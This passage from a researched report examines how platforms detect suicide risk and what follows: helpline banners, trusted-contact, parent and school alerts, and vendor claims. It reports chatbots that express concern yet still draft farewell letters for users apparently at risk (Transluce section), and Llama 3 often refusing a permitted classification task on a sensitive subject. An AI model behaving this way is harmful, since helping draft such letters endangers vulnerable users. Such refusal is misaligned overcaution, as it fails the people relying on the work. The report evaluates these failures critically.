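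The harmless posts in a test set can also be too easy to classify. Blum and colleagues drew 1,300 of their 1,438 harmless posts at random from the forum, after excluding any with a suicide tag or phrases such as "I can't anymore". Only the other 138 used the language of suicide without describing the writer's own suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The detector's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.88 on these harder posts. Platforms get plenty of messages like these, including song lyrics and posts from worried friends.

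The same team then tried to predict which forum users would later write a suicidal post, using only their earlier writing. Fewer than 4% of users wrote one. The model identified 71% of those users, but only one in ten of its flags was correct. If 28% of users had been positive, as in the first test, the same model would have had a PPV of about 52%. So roughly half the drop in PPV from 92% to 10% comes from the rarity of cases, and the rest comes from the harder task.

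None of these tests counts people who never write about how they feel. If only 46.3% of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them, as the meta-analysis suggests, a detector that found 90% of the disclosures would reach only about 42% of people with suicidal thoughts.

### What clinical prediction achieves

Hospitals hold records of past attempts, diagnoses and admissions that platforms lack, so clinical research helps show what to expect from prediction on platforms. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms predicted either death by suicide or self-harm that needed hospital treatment.

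| Outcome and study design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort studies | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |

The algorithms in the cohort studies rated more than half the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. Their likelihood ratios were just under 10, compared with 900 in the invented example. Spittal and colleagues calculate that in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a ratio of 10 would give a PPV of 0.1%. At that PPV, 999 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong. The invented platform has the same base rate, so a classifier with that ratio would have the same PPV there.

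The gap between 46% and 82% shows again how a study's design can make an algorithm look better than it is. A cohort study follows a whole group of patients, most of whom never harm themselves. A case-control study selects people who have harmed themselves and compares them with people who haven't, and the two groups can be easy to tell apart. One of the studies compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people.

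Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment first, and no better than the older questionnaires. They recommend that every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm get an assessment of their needs, whatever their score. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so the algorithms may perform worse than reported.

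Some evidence supports using such scores anyway. In one study that Spittal and colleagues cite, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. A simulation found that follow-up contact could be cost-effective even if the algorithm caught only 17% of cases, at a specificity of 95%. Spittal and colleagues object that everyone below the threshold then goes without help that might have worked. This objection is strong when the help is scarce, such as intensive care after discharge, but much weaker for a helpline number, which a platform can show to millions of people at almost no cost.

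Other clinical studies report similar trade-offs. A meta-analysis, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, found that models predicted suicide attempts fairly well (AUC 0.84) but caught only 51% of non-suicidal self-injury cases, at a specificity of 96%. *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors* studied children in a Brazilian emergency setting and found that two out of three flags from the best model for suicide attempts were wrong.

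*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model covering about 28,000 people in New South Wales, Australia, who were receiving treatment for opioid dependence. With a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 84%, it flagged about 5,160 of them a month, or nearly one in five. Only about 450 of those flagged had not been flagged the month before. Staff responding to the flags would therefore keep getting the same names, and most of those people would not harm themselves in the next 30 days.

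Platforms have access to what a person is writing now, which most hospital records don't include. This may help with short-term prediction, but no company has shown that it does.

### An outside test of ChatGPT's alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment is the closest thing to a public measurement of missed cases in a deployed system. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and receives money from philanthropy and industry, including some of the companies whose products it tests. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens that August.

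The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent account, and none triggered a parent alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics did. The institute takes this to mean that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. ChatGPT also failed to suggest crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that the institute thought called for it.

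OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the testing may have ended before the alerts were working, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that none of them produced a timely alert. The delay could explain some of the misses, but it would also mean that a family has no protection for hours after setting up the feature.

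Tech Times UK reported two alerts across 450 prompts. This can't be read as a sensitivity of 0.4%, because one alert can cover a whole conversation and not every prompt needs one. When an alert is missing, it is also unclear whether the classifier, the threshold, the reviewer or the notification failed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated policy. When the company introduced the alerts, it accepted that some would be false alarms and said it preferred to alert parents, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025). A system built on that preference should rarely miss an explicit statement. The test didn't measure how many false alarms parents get.

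### Differences by language and group

An average error rate can hide much worse results for some users. Blum and colleagues tested an open language model, Llama 3, on Dutch posts without any extra training. It found 34% of the suicidal posts when the instructions were in English, but only 2% when the same instructions were in Dutch. The model missed posts partly because it often refused to answer on such a sensitive subject. After training on labelled examples, it found 88% with English instructions and 84% with Dutch ones. But that training required about 2,000 labelled Dutch posts, and many languages have no such collection.

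There is less evidence on ethnic groups and dialects. Parsapoor, Koudys and Ruocco (2023), in *Suicide risk detection using artificial intelligence*, warn that many text datasets lack demographic, racial and geographic diversity, and that most came from users who were not recruited for having suicidal thoughts or past attempts. They give no error rates by group. There is good reason to expect differences, because a classifier trained on little text in a dialect may mistake its slang for a threat or miss how its speakers express despair, but the size of those differences is unknown.

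Measuring miss rates for each dialect takes far more data than most tests have. Karnam and Joshi's 50 r/SuicideWatch posts, split evenly among five dialects, would leave ten for each. One miss in ten would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 2% to 40%.

Flags can also be wrong more often for one group than for another, even when the classifier is equally accurate for both. American adolescents report suicide attempts about three times as often as adults. In the invented example, at a specificity of 99.9%, tripling the base rate raises PPV from 8.3% to about 21%. A company that publishes a single PPV for all its users will understate how reliable its flags are for teenagers and overstate it for adults.

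### What companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Gaggle all publish numbers about their systems, but none of the numbers below is an error rate for flags.

| Company | What it publishes | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Estimated share of users and messages with signs of risk; how often ChatGPT's replies meet its standards | How many flags are wrong, and how many cases the system misses |
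| Anthropic | How often Claude's replies are appropriate | How well the separate classifier works |
| Meta | Number of referrals to emergency services | How many were needed, and how many people it missed |
| Gaggle | Items scanned, items read by staff, incidents passed to schools | Whether the pupils were at risk |

OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Like Anthropic's success rates, these scores measure the chatbot's replies, not the detection of risk.

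Gaggle's ratio of one incident for every 18 items its staff read comes closest to a positive predictive value (PPV). But it covers every kind of concern, one incident can include several items, and an incident means only that staff judged a school should know.

OpenAI does publish detailed counts in other areas. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026. In August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* listed information about parent alerts that the public still couldn't find, including how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one when it should.

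A company with human reviewers could almost immediately publish the share of flags they confirm, because they already check each one. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because someone has to search unflagged messages for missed cases. If one message in 2,000 is suicidal and the classifier catches 90% of suicidal messages, about one message in 20,000 is a missed case. To find 50 missed cases in a random sample, staff would have to read about a million private messages. Sampling more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold would reduce that number, but it would still miss people like the two r/SuicideWatch users who expressed distress only indirectly, if the classifier scored their messages very low.

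## Helplines and other help offered on the screen

Showing a helpline number is the mildest thing a platform can do after a flag. Nobody else finds out, and a user who doesn't want the number can ignore it. Setting a low threshold for showing it therefore does little harm, but it is less clear how much the number helps people at risk.

### What Claude.ai puts on the screen

According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, when Claude.ai's classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears with crisis helplines and a link to a digital safety plan. The helplines depend on the user's location and come from ThroughLine, which keeps a worldwide directory of verified services. In the United States they include the 988 line and Crisis Text Line.

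Dana could use the banner to reach a trained person by phone, text or online chat without searching for a service late at night. But Dana would have to retell the story from the beginning, because Anthropic sends the helpline nothing from the conversation. That protects Dana's privacy but makes the first few minutes with a counsellor harder.

A safety plan is a short written guide to getting through moments when suicidal thoughts return. It lists the person's warning signs, things that help them cope, people they can contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Clinicians normally write it with the patient. The version linked from Claude.ai comes from Koko, a non-profit that makes free mental health tools. It takes about five minutes and doesn't require an account. Anthropic recommends making the plan at a steadier moment, which could suit someone like Dana, who may feel that a crisis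 line is for people in worse trouble.

Anthropic would rather offer support that a user doesn't need than miss someone who could use it. After a user dismisses the banner, it doesn't reappear for about two hours. This spares a novelist writing about suicide constant interruptions, but someone whose distress worsens during that time would have to rely on Claude's own replies.

Those replies are the other part of the response. Anthropic trains Claude to stay supportive and to encourage contact with trained staff and trusted people, on the grounds that feeling heard and less alone helps a crisis to settle. A supportive reply can still question what a person believes. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how a skilled clinician accepts that a patient is in pain but gently questions the patient's belief that they are a burden, for instance by suggesting that they look at the evidence together. It would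 be terrible for a chatbot to agree that everyone would manage better without Dana, but training on human ratings favours agreeable answers, which makes this kind of mistake easy to make.

Chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to any resources, according to research reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six leading models with clinicians' help. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation.

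### Why people don't use the number

A trial on an earlier Koko product gives some idea of what people do with a list of helplines. In 2017 Koko ran an anonymous app where people posted about stressful situations and other users replied. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether more people would contact a crisis service if the app responded to their reasons for not doing so.

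Koko assigned 39,450 new users at random to one of two versions of the app. Its classifiers, backed by trained moderators in uncertain cases, flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a risk of serious, imminent physical harm, from themselves or from an abuser. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked the 775 in the treatment group how likely they were to try the services, while the 805 in the control group went on using the app as usual.

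Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The app showed the others a menu of common reasons for holding back. Of this group, 53.1% just wanted to chat, 42.5% didn't want anyone to call the police, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% didn't trust professionals and 13.7% had no phone. Tapping a reason brought up a reply of two or three sentences. For example, the app told people who didn't want the police called that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

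Five hours later the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services, and 652 people (41.3%) answered.

| Reported using a crisis service | Treatment | Control | People flagged for each extra person using a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% | 11 |
| Among everyone flagged, counting no answer as no | 20.5% | 16.1% | 23 |

Among those who answered, people in the treatment group were 23% more likely to have used a service (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%), so the effect is probably real but could be very small.

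Both groups saw the list of services, so the trial can't show whether the list did any good. It tested what a short exchange about people's doubts added to the list. The effect of that exchange is also uncertain, because asking people how likely they were to use the services may by itself have prompted some to do so.

The trial also relied on what people said they had done, and it didn't measure whether they felt better or later attempted suicide. For more than two-fifths of those who reported using a service, the results don't show which one. Of the people who had told Koko they weren't in crisis and who answered the follow-up, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them were in crisis after all, but some may have said yes without having contacted anyone. Morris had co-founded Koko, which was then a for-profit company.

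A later tool with a similar aim did much worse. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, nobody who answered the tool's follow-up survey reported using a crisis service. The most common reasons people gave were that they didn't think it would help (46% of responses) and that they had handled it on their own (42%). In a separate daily survey, three participants reported using a crisis resource, but only one had called a crisis line.

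The difference may be partly because Koko's users had come to the app for support and had just posted about a crisis. A few sentences of information are also a poor answer to "I can handle it". Koko's researchers knew from an earlier survey that this was a common reason, but they left it off the menu because they couldn't tell whether a user was wrong about it, and they feared that contradicting people would discourage them from seeking help.

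### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

Persuading people to contact a crisis line is only worthwhile if the line helps them. In July 2022 the United States replaced its ten-digit helpline number with 988 and added more than $1.5 billion in funding to increase crisis centres' capacity and staff. In an April 2026 research letter in JAMA, Patel, Liu and Jena examined whether fewer young people died by suicide after these changes.

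AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports a projection that 39,901 people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if earlier trends had continued (95% confidence interval 38,924 to 40,878). The projection used death records going back to 1999. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer.

| Group | Use of the line | Suicide deaths compared with projection |
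|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 15 to 34 | Contacts from all ages more than doubled | 11.0% lower |
| Same ages, ten states with the largest rise in answered calls | Calls up 146% | 18.2% lower |
| Same ages, ten states with the smallest rise | Calls up 24% | 10.6% lower |
| Americans aged 65 and over | Less likely to use 988 | 4.5% lower |
| Young people in England | No comparable new line | No similar fall |

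An international trend is a less likely explanation because it would probably have shown up in England too. A general fall in mortality is also unlikely, since the researchers found no significant change in cancer deaths.

But suicide deaths fell almost as far below projection in the ten states with the smallest rise in calls as nationally. A straight line through the two groups of states would put the fall at about 9% in a state where calls hadn't risen at all. Two points are a weak basis for a line, and better-staffed crisis centres may help callers more even if no more people call. Still, the figures suggest that much of the fall had causes other than extra calls. Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline* points out that in 2022 the pandemic was ending and new prevention programmes were appearing in schools, in faith communities and on social media. Patel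 and colleagues caution that their study can't establish cause.

The study provides even less evidence about banners. The researchers compared deaths before and after the 2022 launch, and between states, but didn't look at who had seen a helpline number on a screen. Search engines had been showing crisis numbers since long before the launch, which changed the number in those messages and strengthened the service behind it. The study is therefore, at most, evidence that the service helps.

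A banner also depends on someone being free to answer. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that funding falls short of demand in nearly half of US states. The 988 line took more than 25 million contacts in about its first four years, or roughly 130,000 a week. An estimated 1.5 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of risk each week. If one in ten of them contacted a helpline, that would be 150,000 contacts a week, though spread across many countries. The service can also change while the banner stays the same. In July 2025 the US government closed the 988 option for LGBTQ+ young people, who had made up about a tenth of contacts. In April 2026 the health secretary said his department planned to restore it.

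### A phone number and a conversation

A clinician who heard Dana's two sentences wouldn't just give out a phone number and leave. Saltz and Leibowicz object on these grounds to chatbots that end a conversation with a crisis number. They argue that such a response may count as providing resources without being adequate support, and that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that withdrawing when a user mentions suicide may make that person feel dismissed or abandoned, and less willing to seek help again.

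The Koko trial supports the objection, because the most common reason people gave for not using a crisis service was that they just wanted to chat. A chatbot that stops talking and refers them to a crisis service replaces the kind of help they wanted with one they have said they are unlikely to use.

Health services have a better form of referral, the warm handoff, in which one provider personally connects the patient with the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. A platform could imitate a warm handoff by asking Dana's permission to bring a counsellor into the chat and pass on a short summary. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to human support instead of referring them elsewhere. The adolescent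 research involved human providers, so it doesn't show that an introduction from a chatbot would work as well.

A simple banner can reach people no counsellor will ever meet. It needs no reviewers, so a platform could show it to all of the roughly 109,000 people the better classifier flags each week in the earlier invented example. If Koko's short exchange worked as well for them as it did in the trial, counting everyone who didn't answer as a no, about 4,800 more people a week would contact a crisis service. A tenth of that effect would still mean about 480 more people a week. People flagged by mistake would lose a few seconds each.

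On-screen help can also include more than a referral. Koko has offered short self-guided programmes inside the social network Tumblr, on topics such as self-harm and body image. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites a randomised trial of 2,452 adolescents in which a different online programme, lasting 20 to 30 minutes, did better than the comparison programme. The trial suggests that something a person can finish in one sitting may be useful in itself, though it didn't test help in a suicidal crisis.

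Showing a helpline number takes little effort, which is a good reason to show it widely but doesn't justify ending the conversation there. A chatbot can show the number and keep talking with almost no extra effort, as Claude.ai is designed to do. The danger then is that the chatbot's later messages could do harm.

### Concern and assistance in the same reply

Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, published a large test of such conversations in August 2026. Its researchers created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which the researchers had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to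 make the simulated users more realistic.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models. They did worse when a user presented the situation as a practical task. They still helped with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested that the story was about the user, and a few helped with farewell letters.

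Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. Suppose Dana asks for help with a letter to a sister about who should take over the lease and the cat. The chatbot expresses concern, gives a helpline number and then drafts the letter. This is better than drafting it without expressing concern, as an older model might have done. But the reply would still pass if a company checked only whether replies to people at risk included a referral, even though the chatbot also drafted the letter.

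Transluce also used special access to compare the consumer apps with the versions of the models that outside developers use. Apart from the resource banners, the apps were not generally safer. The banner may therefore be the main protection the app adds, and it does not change the letter.

These results don't show how often such replies occur in real life, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users to be difficult cases. Simulation also can't show whether a reply helped anyone. But it lets researchers test every model with the same simulated user, without exposing a real person to a bad answer.

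Refusing every request of this kind would fail the novelist, and perhaps Dana, who might only be moving abroad. Before drafting anything, the chatbot could ask Dana what the letter is for and whether Dana is thinking about suicide. A method called QPR (question, persuade, refer) similarly trains members of the public to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and then refer them to it.

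## Alerts to parents, schools and chosen contacts

A user can ignore a helpline number, but an alert lets someone else decide what to do next. That person may be able to sit with Dana tonight. The alert also reveals something Dana may have told nobody, and the company can't take it back if the flag was wrong. So it matters a lot who receives the alert and whether the flagged person had any say in choosing them.

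### A contact the user has chosen

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which began in May 2026, gives the user the most control. In ChatGPT's settings, an adult user can name one other adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver. OpenAI sends that person an invitation explaining the role, and the feature starts only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can ask someone else. Either person can end the arrangement later.

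Suppose Dana has named a sister as a contact. When the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns Dana that it may notify the sister and suggests a few opening lines in case Dana would rather write to her first. Trained reviewers then look at the case, within an hour if OpenAI meets its target. If they agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the sister an email, text message or app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks her to check in with Dana, and links to advice on handling the conversation.

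The notice includes nothing Dana wrote. That protects Dana's privacy, but the sister has to ask to find out whether Dana made a vague remark or described a plan. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not reflect exactly what the person is going through.

The feature works only for people who set it up beforehand and have someone to name, and isolated people may have nobody. Dana, who feels like a burden, might also hesitate to ask anyone to be her contact. OpenAI supports the feature by citing expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. That is a good reason to involve Dana's sister, but it doesn't show that an automated notice is a good way to do it.

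### Alerts to parents

Teenagers have less choice about who is alerted, because the alert goes to whichever parent is linked to or supervises their account. OpenAI and Meta together now run three such systems.

| Alert | What sets it off | Human review before sending |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, linked teen account | Signs of acute distress in a chat | Yes |
| Instagram search | A few searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period | Meta's announcement mentions none |
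| Meta AI chat | A chat that suggests the teenager may be at risk | Yes, for every flagged chat |

Instagram already blocked searches for terms clearly associated with suicide and self-harm, and showed helplines instead. Under the system it announced in February 2026, it also alerts the parent when a teenager repeatedly tries such searches. Meta counts searches for phrases that promote suicide or self-harm, phrases that suggest the teenager wants to do either, and the words "suicide" and "self-harm" on their own. The alert arrives by email, text or WhatsApp and in the app, with expert advice on how to raise the subject.

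A teenager worried about a friend or working on a school project could set off this alert within a minute. Blocking the results may also raise the count of searches, since someone who gets no results will often reword the search and try again.

In July 2026, Meta launched the alerts for chats with Meta AI, which it had only promised in February, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. It said it would offer them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of the year. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta extended the search alerts to Facebook in late October.

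Both companies accept some unnecessary alerts to miss fewer teenagers in danger, though Meta admits that too many would make all of them less useful. Since neither company publishes an error rate, a parent who gets an alert can't tell how seriously to take it.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity founded in memory of a teenager who died by suicide after seeing harmful content online, called Instagram's alerts "flimsy", and its chief executive, Andy Burrows, said they risk causing more harm than good (O'Sullivan, 2026, *London charity criticises Instagram's new parent alerts*). Josh Golin of Fairplay, an American non-profit, told Ortutay that Meta was shifting the burden to parents instead of fixing its products. He added that children deserve protection whether or not their parents use the supervision tools.

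Golin's second point is hard to rebut, because a teenager whose parents never turned on supervision gets the blocked search and the helpline, but no adult hears about it. There is some evidence on Burrows's prediction about what happens in families after an alert.

### What parents did after an alert

MMGuardian is a paid app that scans the texts, searches and social media on a child's phone. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) reports how 217 American parents said they reacted to a suicide alert from the app. Most answered within two days of receiving the alert.

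Before the alert, 32% of the parents did not know of any risk of suicide or self-harm. This is the best argument for such alerts, since the researchers cite estimates that 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm have never told their parents. Most of the other parents already knew a good deal, and about two-thirds of the children were in treatment at the time.

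Parents had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts since subscribing, but the latest alert was the first for 42% of them, and at least one parent reported 200. A parent who has had dozens of alerts may grow more anxious with each one or stop taking them seriously, and the survey can't show which is more common.

About 72% of the parents said the alert had brought them closer to their child, but about a quarter thought it had damaged their child's trust in them. An alert could do both in the same family, by starting an honest talk while reminding the child that someone was reading their messages.

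These results leave out the parents most likely to have received a false alarm. The researchers first screened out anyone who felt no concern after reading the alert. Of the 290 who then completed most of the survey, another 73 said they hadn't been concerned, and the researchers dropped them too. If none of those 73 felt closer to their child, including them would lower the share of parents who did from 72% to 54%.

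Nobody asked the children themselves about trust, and a parent's guess is weak evidence of it. Two days is also too soon to know whether the child will confide in the parent next time. The parents were volunteers who were probably more interested in mental health than most, and more than half had had suicidal thoughts themselves.

What the parents said they did is more informative.

| After the alert, the parent | Share of parents |
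|---|---|
| Asked the child directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked the child directly about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the time the child spent alone | Nearly half |
| Locked away dangerous items at home | About a third |
| Restricted the child's phone or device | Nearly a third |
| Reduced the child's time with friends | Just under 10% |

Most parents told the child they loved them and tried to learn more. Few punished the child or ignored the alert. These answers count against Burrows's prediction, at least for parents who paid for monitoring and were worried enough to take part.

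But about a quarter of these worried parents never asked about suicidal thoughts, though the answer would have told them how serious things were. Burke and colleagues suggest that some may not have known how to ask, or may have wrongly believed that asking would put the idea in the child's head. They also warn that a child may experience losing a phone as punishment and say less next time. Losing the phone can also cut the child off from friends, and young people are more likely to confide in friends than in parents. The expert advice that OpenAI and Meta attach to their notices could help if parents read it before talking to their child.

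### How school monitoring works

About 1,500 American school districts use Gaggle to monitor some six million pupils, according to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). The software scans what pupils write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on any device where they have logged in to a school account. When it finds a possible sign of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem may be serious.

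GoGuardian's Beacon monitors searches, email, social media and chats with AI on school devices, and alerts staff whom the school has chosen. GoGuardian also offers an optional team of human reviewers who check "active planning" alerts around the clock (GoGuardian, 2021). A school without that option has to rely on its own staff to sort the alerts.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* lists Gaggle among the vendors without a human review team, which contradicts both Bryan and Lurye's account and Gaggle's own figures. The study relied on the information on vendors' websites in early 2024. If trained researchers can get this wrong from a vendor's website, a parent or head teacher could too.

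Pupils take these laptops home, so alerts also arrive when the school is closed. In a trial before Beacon's launch, GoGuardian (2019) found that 80% of the notifications needing action came during school hours. Nearly every American child then got a school device during the pandemic, so the share arriving at night and on weekends is probably higher now.

Ten of the 14 vendors in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* send after-hours alerts to administrators named in advance. When the danger looks imminent, Gaggle phones school officials, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police for a welfare check. Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) found that many schools send weekend and holiday alerts straight to the local police (*Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, a TIME essay based on their research at RAND).

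Designing alerts for a quick response at night can also weaken security. Gaggle's links to screenshots opened without a password so that staff could respond quickly from their phones. When reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents through these links. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours.

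### False alarms at school

The clearest public count of false alarms comes from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis which found that Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One pupil told Lurye that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

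Gaggle's reviewers had already screened all these incidents and forwarded them to the district. Nationally, they forward only about one in 18 of the items they read. If Lawrence is typical, only about one in three of the incidents they forward matter to a school. This positive predictive value covers any concern a school might have, including nudity and violence, and the figure for suicide risk alone could be higher or lower. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts, and Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* reports that it has since replaced Gaggle with a product from ManagedMethods.

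The speed at which reviewers work may explain some of the false alarms. *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal analysis of Gaggle, cites critics who say low-paid contract reviewers are expected to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 300 an hour, a reviewer has 12 seconds per incident, which is very little time to recognise that a flagged text is a homework assignment.

Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, about 10% of the district, in one year. Many of the alerts concerned violence or bullying, and nothing shows that the pupils flagged were the ones having suicidal thoughts. The similarity to the 10.3% of American adolescents who report serious thoughts of suicide in a year is therefore not evidence that the alerts were accurate.

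Some staff value even the mistaken alerts. A counsellor at one Vancouver high school told Bryan and Lurye that an alert was a chance to meet a pupil she might not otherwise have known. Another said that families often don't know anything is wrong. School staff and health care providers told RAND about pupils at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would have missed, K-12 Dive reports. A count of false alarms doesn't capture these benefits.

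What happens after an alert depends on whether the school has anyone to respond. Vancouver's latest three-year contract costs $328,036, roughly the price of one extra counsellor. Boudreaux told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. GoGuardian promotes Beacon by pointing out that more than half of public schools report too little mental health staff or funding. This shortage makes automated detection attractive, but it also means that many alerts go to people with no time to act on them.

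Schools can respond badly, too. A teacher told the RAND researchers that after an alert, a school suspended a pupil with a mental health problem instead of arranging for the pupil to see a counsellor. RAND's 2023 report found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from such software. The three researchers write that no study had followed up flagged pupils to see whether they were at risk, or looked for at-risk pupils the software had missed.

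### The Beacon county comparison

One study, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, compares youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 other counties. Rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

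The study uses difference-in-differences. Suppose both groups start with 10 deaths per 100,000 young people. If the rate is later 10 in the comparison counties and 7.4 in the Beacon counties, the estimated effect of Beacon is a reduction of 2.6 deaths per 100,000. That estimate is correct only if the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without Beacon.

There are reasons to doubt that they would have. Counties were not randomly assigned to use Beacon, and districts that buy suicide prevention software and keep using it for years may also have more money, more counsellors or more determined leaders. Choosing counties for "sustained" use also leaves out places that tried Beacon and gave up, perhaps because it wasn't helping. Adjusting for demographics and region doesn't remove these differences.

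The timing adds two problems. Beacon went on sale in February 2019, so 2018 is the only full year of data before its launch, and one year can't show whether the two groups of counties already had different trends. The pandemic then fell between the "before" and "after" periods. Schools closed for much longer in some places than in others, and any resulting difference in suicide rates would look like an effect of the software.

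The result could also understate any benefit, because schools in some comparison counties may have used Beacon or a rival such as Gaggle. From January 2020, GoGuardian offered a version of Beacon free to every customer of its main school product.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. An alert can prevent a death only if the software monitors the young person, flags them in time, and the response works. In the clinical research, algorithms with access to hospital records flagged 45% of the people who later died by suicide. If Beacon did as well and monitored every young person in a county, the response would have to prevent 59% of the deaths among those flagged to lower the rate by 26.4%. If it monitored only half of them, even preventing every death among those flagged would lower the rate by only 22.5%. Beacon would need to detect risk much better than the hospital algorithms,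 and schools would need to respond well almost every time.

A smaller effect is possible, and the study's abstract says that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian has been less careful. In a May 2025 post about the study, the company repeated that the researchers drew no causal conclusion but added that the findings "strongly suggest" such tools may help (GoGuardian, 2025). In a September press release, it listed the 26% figure as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

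The company seems to have done at least some of the research itself. The May post refers to "researchers" as if they were outsiders, but its footnote begins "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data". The post names no author or source of funding. A vendor's involvement doesn't make a result wrong, but the analysis involved many choices about which counties counted as users, which years to compare and what to adjust for. An independent team should repeat it with those choices fixed in advance.

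### How vendors count lives saved

In the same press release, GoGuardian says that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to a footnote, 18,623 is the number of students at risk of harm that Beacon's alerts notified schools about between March 2020 and July 2024. GoGuardian therefore counted every student it sent an alert about as protected from harm.

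The claim would be true only if every one of those alerts was correct, every student was heading for physical harm, and every school prevented it. If only a third of the alerts mattered, as with Gaggle's in Lawrence, about 6,200 students would have had a real problem, and many of them would never have come to physical harm even without an alert.

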